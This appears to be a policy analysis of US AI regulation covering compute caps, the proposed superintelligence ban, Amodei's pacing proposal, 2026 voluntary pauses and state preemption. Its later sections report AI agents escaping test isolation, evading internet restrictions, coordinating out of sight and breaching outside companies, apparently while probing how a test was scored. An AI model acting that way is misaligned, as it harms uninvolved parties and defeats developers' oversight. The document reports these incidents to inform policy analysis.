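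Proposed caps also differ in how much room they leave for better training methods. Even at the slowest estimate of efficiency gains, about threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. At sixfold a year, that drop would happen in less than four years. Setting the cap at 10²⁴ when a dangerous model is expected at 10²⁷ leaves room for those years of progress.

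A low cap is harder to enforce than a high one. Inspectors would easily notice a site that draws 420 megawatts, but a thousand chips fit in an ordinary data centre. A developer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year with about 200 A100s. A high cap, however, goes out of date sooner. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's cap of 10²⁵ FLOP is a compromise between the two. It is also practical, because developers already have to estimate for the EU whether they exceed it.

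### From a six-month pause to a ban

The best-known call for a halt is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. They asked laboratories to pause for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but the leading laboratories kept training. The proposed pause covered systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and the letter gave no limit in FLOP.

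In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. The article *Superintelligence ban* lists Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, along with the businessmen Richard Branson and Steve Wozniak. The statement aimed to prevent an eventual result until its conditions were met, whereas the 2023 letter had sought to pause the next round of training for a minimum period. Sanders and Casar's bill combines elements of the letter and the statement.

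### The case for a halt

Supporters of a halt start from the premise that developers know little in advance about what a model will be able to do. Tests help only partly, since they can't find dangers that testers don't think to look for. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, opposes a full halt, but he estimates that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his guess, and he doesn't derive it from a published model.

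The incident is also a problem for any policy that relies on testing a model after training it. MeriTalk reports that the OpenAI models were being tested when they broke out of an isolated environment and reached the internet, so the testing itself caused the damage. Better isolation may prevent a repeat. But if each generation needs stronger isolation, evaluators can't be sure it is strong enough until they know what the model can do, which they run the test to find out. A halt on training avoids this problem because the more dangerous model is never built.

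The last part of the argument is that some mistakes can't be corrected. *Superintelligence ban* reports that supporters believe existing methods of containing and controlling AI may fail once it surpasses human intelligence, and that even limited experiments could have irreversible results. Some employees of AI companies agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who backs the bill, believes an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. His view deserves some weight because he works in the industry, but it is an opinion about a kind of system nobody has yet observed.

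Sanders does not claim to know that disaster is coming. In a Senate speech in December he accepted that the fears might be misplaced and said he would "rather be safe than sorry", according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. A rough calculation shows when this reasoning works. Counting only the lives of people alive today, a pause is worth its cost if

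Δp × N > B × T

where Δp is the amount by which the pause lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, N is the world's population, B is the number of lives that more advanced AI would save each year, and T is the length of the pause in years. About 60 million people die annually. Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A one-year pause would then cost 6 million lives, and with a population of 8 billion it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points.

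That is a low bar for anyone who thinks the risk is around 10%, which is why many supporters find the case so strong. But the answer depends heavily on Δp, the amount by which a pause would reduce the risk, and a high risk doesn't guarantee any reduction. If the pause lets a less careful developer take the lead, Δp is negative. Most of the serious objections to a pause are reasons to think Δp is small.

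### Objections to a halt, and the replies

The objection about lost benefits concerns B instead. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Tom's Hardware reports that a person who claimed to have terminal lung cancer asked Ansari to reconsider her call for a pause because AI-powered research might save his life.

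Casar, who also hopes for medical breakthroughs, replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Many specialised medical models use far less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and researchers could continue to use general models that companies had already released. This answers only part of the objection, because Amodei's hopes rest largely on general models becoming more capable than they are now. His forecast would raise B well above the figure in the calculation. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the required reduction in risk would rise to about 0.4 percentage points for each year of delay, which is still much smaller than the risks that many supporters of a halt have in mind.

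Rivals abroad are a bigger difficulty. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would instruct the new department to seek such agreements with the State Department's help and would use export controls to slow other countries, but the domestic pause would begin before any agreement was reached.

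Whether an agreement is possible depends on what each side would do if it could trust the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to continue even if its rival stops, so an agreement needs penalties that make cheating unattractive. In an assurance game, each side would rather stop if its rival stops too, and continues only because it fears stopping alone. Some industry leaders describe an assurance game. Sanders's office reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused. Amodei said something similar the following month. If they mean it, reliable verification would provide much of what an agreement needs. These remarks don't show whether the Chinese government sees the choice the same way, or whether the executives would keep their word.

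Trump's statement to the UN that the United States is "leading now over China by a lot" weakens this objection a little. A country with a large lead could pause briefly without losing it, though the bill's pause might not be short. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach. He had earlier urged Trump and President Xi of China to make an "enforceable, verifiable" deal.

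To verify a cap, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they are computing, and whether several smaller jobs are parts of one large run. Export and sales records help locate chips, although they omit smuggled ones. Cloud companies' records and power readings help identify what the chips are computing, at least when the operator cooperates. Detecting a split run is hardest, because a developer can divide training between sites, or save the model just below the cap and continue training it elsewhere. Inspectors would have to trace a model's history as well as add up its operations.

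The MIRI researchers respond with strict controls, including tracking AI chips and checking how they are used. Supporters can also point out that verification needn't be perfect, because a company that wants to sell a model must eventually show it to customers, and prison terms give its staff a reason to report a violation or refuse to take part in it. These pressures work best on commercial developers within the country, and much less well on a foreign government that wants the model for its own use and can punish people who talk.

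A cap on training does not stop research into doing more with the same compute. Its opponents can argue that a halt would move talent from building larger models to building more efficient ones, which are easier to hide and cheaper to copy. The bill lets the department lower its compute figure each year, and the ban on precursor characteristics applies however much compute a model took. The MIRI researchers would go further and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. That addresses the gap but places a heavy burden on governments, which would have to police ideas and small experiments as well as data centres.

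Efficiency research also affects what happens when a pause ends. Suppose that during a two-year pause, the compute available for the largest runs grew fourfold a year and methods became three times as efficient each year. The first run afterwards could use 16 times the compute with methods 9 times as efficient, which is equivalent to using 144 times the compute with the old methods. Developers would have no experience with the models in between. The jump would probably be smaller, since investors buy fewer chips when nobody may use them for large runs. A regulator could also reduce it by raising the cap gradually, a choice the bill would leave to the new department.

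### Amodei's proposal to slow down without stopping

In his September essay, Amodei proposes "pacing" AI development, which he distinguishes from halting it. Developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He says he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to contribute heavily to building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do.

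His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

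Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models then were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models offer plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument supports a halt almost as well as it supports a slower pace, since researchers could study today's models while nobody trained new ones. Amodei (2026) rejects a halt for other reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because of authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely.

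The November essay outlines legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also slow frontier progress in general and limit how quickly one generation of AI can help produce the next, so that AI could not fully take over its own improvement. These speed limits are the most unusual part of the proposal, since neither a compute cap nor a competency standard directly restricts that pace.

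The speed of each development cycle might matter. Suppose the next generation takes six months to build, and each generation halves the time needed for the one after it. The total is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never exceeds 12, so in theory any number of generations could fit within a year. In practice, chips and experiments would slow the process well before that, but evaluators could still run out of time. A compulsory wait of, say, 90 days before each new model is allowed to help build its successor would limit development to at most about four generations a year.

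Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter wait. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), it will hold a new frontier model for 14 days before using it in research to improve later ones. The delay may give evaluators time to find an obvious fault, but it would still allow 26 generations a year, which would hardly restrain a fast cycle of self-improvement.

People who want a halt consider all this too weak. Sanders's slogan for his bill is that a driver heading for a cliff should hit the brakes, not merely ease off the accelerator. Casar objects to letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which he says no other industry is allowed to do. In the November essay, Amodei partly addresses Casar's objection by asking for legislation. He doesn't address Sanders's, because he would still let companies train more capable models while the methods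 for controlling them are incomplete.

Others think Amodei wants too much. Phillips reports that people in the industry immediately criticized his call for a legal speed limit, and the Trump administration opposes what it regards as burdensome regulation. Amodei mentions accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. A leading company can indeed afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a small competitor. This is a reason to examine the details of the legislation he wants, but it doesn't affect his argument about self-improvement.

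OpenAI's leaders have moved towards a similar position. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They also proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would depend on tests of a model rather than its training compute, so someone would have to solve the same definition problem as in the Sanders bill.

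### What the voluntary pauses of 2026 covered

Both companies had already stopped some of their own work. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported OpenAI's broader pause in September, and Phillips reported the delay Anthropic announced at the end of November. Several of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a developer rewards a model for good results.

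| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement-learning tasks | Several weeks for the riskier tasks |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
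| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | A delay of at least six weeks |

These pauses are evidence that a large developer can identify a risky kind of training and stop it at short notice. A government order to do the same would therefore be workable, at least for a company that cooperated. The August pauses also show a weakness in compute rules. They applied to post-training and testing, when a developer can do dangerous work with a model that finished pre-training months earlier. The pause in the Sanders bill would cover such work because it forbids fine-tuning and modification as well as new training.

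OpenAI's first pause does not seem to have solved the problem. On 20 September, about three weeks after the company restarted its largest run, an agent in training evaded a restriction on its internet access, and OpenAI imposed the broader pause within days. Two weeks may have been too short, or the company may have fixed a different fault. OpenAI made the end of the September pause depend on better safeguards instead of a date, which was probably an improvement, although the company still judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough.

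Sanders's office is sceptical of such restraint. On 3 September it pointed out that major AI companies had said they would halt or pause if their technology became too hard to operate safely, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. The office was too dismissive of the August pauses, which interrupted real work. But each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and outsiders learned about it mainly from the company. Weeks of delay also harm a developer much less than an indefinite halt would. We can therefore learn little from the pauses about whether inspectors could detect a secret training run, or whether a company would obey a legal pause while it believed that a foreign rival was catching up.

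## Should US states be barred from making their own AI rules?

Congress has also considered a moratorium that would restrict state legislatures instead of AI developers. This is a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress often preempts state rules by replacing them with a national rule, but the moratorium that reached the Senate in 2025 would have blocked state AI rules for ten years without a national rule to replace them.

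### From the ten-year bar to two executive orders

A House committee proposed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025, and Stout (2025) defended it that month as a sound way to govern a new technology. Republicans put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that could pass the Senate by a simple majority. Senate rules let opponents challenge parts of such a bill that aren't mainly about the budget. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures thought the moratorium broke these rules because its main effect was to limit state authority. An early Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, linking it to spending.

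On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* takes the vote as a sign of growing discomfort with centralising authority over AI. The count probably exaggerates that discomfort, because Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was going to lose. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but argues that the pressure to centralise persists.

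In November, President Trump asked Republicans to put preemption in the annual defence bill or pass it separately. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) reports that several House Republicans considered this federal overreach, and that a separate bill seemed unlikely to win the 60 Senate votes it would need. Lawmakers published the defence bill on 7 December without a moratorium. The next morning, according to StateScoop (2025), Trump promised an executive order instead.

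President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, and a photograph in Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, shows Senator Ted Cruz beside him. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force to challenge, according to Sidley's *Unpacking the December 11, 2025 Executive Order*. States with such laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money.

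None of this repeals a state law. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), says a president has no authority to do so. But lawsuits can still pressure a state. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since the Carnegie Endowment had found that Colorado's leaders were already considering revisions in September 2025.

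In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a single, fairly light national rulebook. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't itself change the law. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the administration's approach "managed federalism", because states would keep their authority in theory while the federal government constrained it in practice. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission lacks the power to override such laws.

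Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory federal licensing of new models. Because an executive order directs federal agencies, it doesn't by itself stop a state from requiring a licence. Together, the two orders discourage strict state rules and reject one of the strictest federal rules that could replace them.

### The cost of fifty sets of rules

Supporters of a moratorium worry most about cost. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that compliance costs are largely fixed, so they burden small companies most. Suppose complying with one state's AI law costs $100,000 a year. Complying with fifty such laws would cost $5 million a year, which is half the revenue of a company that takes in $10 million and 0.05% of the revenue of one that takes in $10 billion.

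That calculation assumes that each law requires separate work, but the work often overlaps. For example, a company that meets New York's deadline for reporting safety incidents will usually meet California's longer one too. ICLE itself says that a national company must follow the most restrictive rules from every state. If one product can satisfy them all, the company pays to comply with one strict set of rules rather than fifty separate ones.

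Costs do add up when rules conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gives an example in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Companies cannot meet both demands, however careful they are, and only a legislature or a court can resolve the conflict.

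The available estimates are little help in judging how common such conflicts are. CCIA's chief economist calculated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. Marar's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) cites a study that found 33% fewer new apps than expected in Europe after the EU adopted its privacy regulation. But that regulation is a single law for the whole EU, so the study is evidence that strict rules can reduce the number of new apps, and a strict national law could have the same effect.

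States also enact far fewer AI laws than they propose. CCIA counted 1,134 state bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The Carnegie Endowment found that the few states debating rules for developers were mostly considering transparency, and that no state was about to set policy for the whole industry. New York and Connecticut have since adopted significant AI laws, so the burden is growing, but companies are still far from facing fifty separate regimes.

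### A new technology and old laws

Supporters also argue that legislators don't yet know enough to write good rules. ICLE points out that "AI" covers many different methods, so a law about AI in general may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. It favours a waiting period like the one Congress gave commercial spaceflight in 2004, when Congress restricted new safety regulations to let the industry develop first.

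The comparison has limits. The spaceflight law mainly held back federal rules that would protect the people on board, who must accept the risks in writing before they fly. It left the government free to protect people on the ground. Many people affected by AI are more like those on the ground. A job applicant, for instance, may not know that an employer's software rejected her.

Not knowing what AI will do is also a weak reason to make states wait as long as ten years to regulate it. If nobody can predict what AI will do, nobody can know that rules will still be premature in 2035. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects even to a three-year bar because three years is "a lifetime in AI". People who want to halt large training runs also argue from this uncertainty, but they conclude that developers, rather than legislators, should wait.

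ICLE replies that a moratorium on AI-specific laws would leave much existing law in force. An injured person could still sue for negligence, consumer-protection law would still cover false claims about a product, and civil-rights law would still forbid hiring discrimination by people or algorithms. This answers much of the worry about familiar harms, and a new AI law that only repeats the law against fraud adds little.

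Existing law works less well when the harm is hard to detect or too large to compensate. A rejected applicant needs to know that software judged her before she can challenge it, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. ICLE would leave risks on that scale to Congress, which is reasonable, but Congress has not yet passed a law that deals with them.

### The missing federal rule

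Opponents of a moratorium cite Congress's inaction as the main reason to let states continue. Schneier (2025) argues in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that states have become the only effective means of countering the concentrated power of AI companies. Supporters answer that a pause would give Congress time to write a better national law. But a pause could also make Congress less likely to write one, because companies that face many state laws have a reason to ask Congress for a single standard, and a moratorium would remove that reason.

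The March framework didn't fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* welcomed it but noted that it included no transparency or safety-testing requirements for the companies that build the most advanced models.

The federal government has sometimes intervened without a new law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government can therefore act quickly against particular models, but these interventions gave companies no published standard to meet.

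State enforcement can also deter companies from careless behaviour. Route Fifty's *How preemption worsens the AI accountability gap* (2026) accepts that inconsistent rules raise costs, especially for small firms, but argues that removing the states' enforcement powers would leave the public more exposed. Reason, by contrast, argues that complicated state laws protect big companies from competition, because start-ups can't afford the lawyers, and considers Anthropic's support for regulation a warning sign. This argument has some force against Colorado's original act, which had no compute threshold, but much less against the California and New York laws, which largely spare small companies.

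Opponents of a moratorium also value states as places to try out different rules. Fiefia says states can give Congress tested examples to build on. State experiments work best for rules about how AI is used. If Utah regulates therapy chatbots and Nevada doesn't, researchers can compare the two states.

Rules about training are harder to test this way. As another Lawfare article explains, companies don't train a separate version of their leading models for each state, so one state's training rule may change the product for the whole country. Researchers would then have no unaffected state for comparison. A state could still learn whether a disclosure law produces useful reports, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks such experiments may be valuable for now.

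### States police uses, Congress governs models

Some supporters of preemption came to doubt the campaign for it. ICLE's *Beyond a Moratorium: Toward a Competency-Based Approach to AI Governance*, written as state legislatures prepared for their 2026 sessions, calls the industry's pleas for federal preemption or a moratorium "desperate". It also mentions companies' hopes that courts would strike down state laws under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how much states may burden interstate trade even when Congress hasn't acted. The article describes these approaches as legally plausible but politically risky for long-term AI governance. Its title doesn't make clear whether "competency" means an AI system's skill at a job or a government's fitness to regulate it.

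The usual compromise divides regulation between the federal government and the states. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), an article for the venture capital firm a16z, proposes that Congress govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. The firm invests in AI companies, but governors of both parties have endorsed a similar division. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association proposed in November 2026 that the federal government oversee national and international risks while states govern AI's use in areas they already oversee.

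Many rules fit this division fairly well, but others don't:

| Kind of rule | Who would make it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing fraud committed with AI | States | Offenders may be in another state |
| Licensing AI to do part of a doctor's job | States | The state may need test results from the developer |
| Testing models for help with weapons | Congress | No federal law requires it yet |
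| Compensation for harm from a faulty model | States | A large award may change how developers train models |
| Safety reports from frontier developers | Disputed | The duty falls on developers but may leave the model unchanged |

Under this compromise, states would set most competency standards for AI, because they already license many of the people who do the same jobs. Congress would set most compute thresholds. The ten-year bar would probably have stopped states from setting either.

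Liability law shows why the boundary between use and development is hard to draw. ICLE counts negligence and product liability among the existing laws that would protect the public under a moratorium. But a court that makes a developer pay for a badly designed model is judging how the company built it, and the company may then change the model for every state. The compromise would forbid a state law requiring the same change. Many proposals try to avoid this problem by exempting "generally applicable" laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* finds very little agreement among experts about what that phrase covers.

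State laws on frontier developers are the most disputed case. California's SB 53 applies specifically to AI developers, so on a simple reading it covers a matter for Congress rather than the states. But it is mainly a disclosure law and doesn't tell developers how to train a model.

This matters for the constitutional argument too. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the farms were in other states. Lawfare argues that AI is different because companies can't divide training by state. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard, but a developer would have to train a second model. That is a good reason to treat state training rules differently from the pork law, but it doesn't apply to a duty to publish a report, which requires no second model. Perault and Ramaswamy object more broadly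 that proposals in California and New York would impose costs on other states far greater than their local benefits. Deciding whether they are right would require better measurements of those costs and benefits.

### The FRONTIER Act after the November elections

Congress's main attempt at the compromise began as a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) covered the draft in June 2026. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

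The pair introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for companies that deploy AI. Listing these areas makes the boundary clearer than a general distinction between use and development would. Courts would still have to decide how to treat a company that retrains a model for hospitals and also runs the resulting system.

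The November elections changed the bill's prospects and its content. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan then released an outline of a new version based on "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would stay in force. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

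A federal floor addresses the fear that Congress will replace strong state laws with a weak national one, but it doesn't give companies a single set of rules. It also requires someone to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal act gave developers 15 days to report any serious incident, while a state gave them 72 hours but covered only cyberattacks. The state law would have a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents. Butler proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own, and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

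A post by the Institute for Law & AI recommends preempting narrow categories of state law one at a time, over several years, as problems appear. It argues that the United States has always divided authority over important new technologies this way. The approach suits the present evidence, which includes some real conflicts between state rules but no good estimate of their total cost. Its drawback is that companies would face each conflict until Congress resolved it.

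Trahan's version would still need Trump's signature, and Senate Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. States are likely to act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. On a panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

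## Can rules for particular uses deal with the dangers of general models?

Until Congress agrees on a law for frontier models, much American AI regulation will consist of state rules about how people use AI. Some people think uses are the right thing to regulate anyway. Critics reply that some of the worst dangers come from models that nobody has put to a particular use.

### Why regulate uses?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case for use-based rules. They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy and think regulators are right to concentrate on its use, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers.

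One of their reasons is that a model often has no way to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone who asks for a persuasive email to an employee of a large company may be selling something, or may be phishing, which means tricking the recipient into giving away a password or other access. The email could be identical either way, and only the sender knows the rest of the plan. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless for marketing, but accepting them would help fraudsters. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

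Stout similarly argues that in most of the situations that worry people, the problem is that someone can obtain and use a particular capability, not that the model exists.

Use-based rules can also cover small models, which compute thresholds leave out. Frazier and Reddie point out that bias, unreliable answers and disinformation arise in models far below the thresholds. They describe a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals. If a company sold it to rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, the records there could differ so much from its training data that its answers became unreliable. A competency rule could require the company to test the model on records like the clinics' own.

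Regulators who oversee an industry know what can go wrong in it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI in aviation has had to meet existing safety standards, largely because regulators can penalise companies that fall short. They say regulation has gone worse in social media. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty vehicle, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Sector regulation therefore seems to work best when the harm is visible and a regulator is already responsible for it. A general chatbot that people use for help with homework, legal questions and loneliness does not meet these conditions well.

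Like ICLE, Max Fenkell of Scale AI thinks existing law already covers many uses of AI. He thinks companies mainly lack clear guidance on how to comply, and he wants agencies to tell them how outside testing of their AI systems can show compliance. Scale AI sells AI testing, so it would gain from such guidance, but companies do lack clear guidance on how to comply.

Under use-based rules, a company or university may train any model it likes, as long as nobody puts it to a use the law restricts. This freedom to do research is one of the main attractions of the approach, but it also gives rise to the most serious objection.

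### Systems that do harm well

A competency rule protects people from systems that do a job badly. A driving test, for example, keeps incompetent drivers off the road but doesn't stop a skilled driver from working for bank robbers. Many of the dangers that people fear from general models come from capable systems being used for harm. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers is dangerous because it is good at the task, and the criminal will not apply for a licence to use it.

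Use-based regulation in the broader sense covers the criminal, since breaking into computers is already illegal. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains why this may not be enough. He imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a purely use-based system, the police would have to respond to each fraud, while the model's developer might have little or no duty to prevent the next one. If investigators could close 100 cases a day, they would need 100 days to clear one day of fraud. A single fix by the developer might have prevented most of the cases, and it seems unfair to make taxpayers pay for all the policing.

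The other danger is loss of control, in which a system does something harmful that neither its developer nor its user intended, so there may be no criminal to punish. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies give systems important work only after the systems have done well at less important work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a power station. Some systems might behave well only while people were watching, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem that testing, and AI itself, can help to solve.

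This reply depends on the assumptions that an early failure does little damage and that the developer responds to it promptly. Events in 2026 cast doubt on both.

### The breaches of 2026

The swarm attack that alarmed Amodei began during a July 2026 test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out advanced cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models had escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests and had left off the filters it uses in its products.

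The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI also found that its models had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It reported in late July that it had found nothing else as serious.

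OpenAI first said that the models had gone to "extreme lengths" to get the answers to the test. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

The official findings came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. It called the episode a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends) as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. METR and Redwood couldn't say much about those earlier weeks, because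 OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)).

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

The incidents count against the idea that a system's early failures are harmless. OpenAI's agents behaved much like the robot that steals the paperclips, and they did it during a test, harming a company that had no part in it. Narayanan and Kapoor also assumed that the makers of such a system would shut it down at once. Signs of the behaviour had appeared in May, but OpenAI deactivated the prototype only after the breach.

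Frazier and Reddie wrote in 2025 that a small system in a sensitive field may do more harm than a large model "confined to a research lab". That is still true if the model stays confined, but the July breach shows that confinement can fail. A regulator therefore can't treat a model as harmless just because nobody outside the company uses it.

The evidence is also limited because the breaches were not catastrophes. Hugging Face's own staff and software detected and stopped the intrusion. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that more observation could settle the question. But they also expected agents trained to pursue a single goal over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, which now looks too optimistic, at least for computer security.

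### Which rules could have covered them?

The table compares the breaches with two more familiar kinds of harm. "Internal deployment" here includes tests that a developer runs inside the company.

| Case | Rule on use | Rule on internal deployment | Rule on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Unlikely to apply, since the models had no customer and no licensed job | Could require isolation, monitoring and action on warning signs | A low cap could have prevented the prototype; a threshold could have triggered safety duties |
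| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | Unlikely to apply, for the same reason | Could require a check of the test's configuration | As above, if the models were large enough |
| A fraudster uses a publicly released model | Applies after the fraud, if the police can find the offender | Does not apply | Helps only if it makes the developer guard against misuse |
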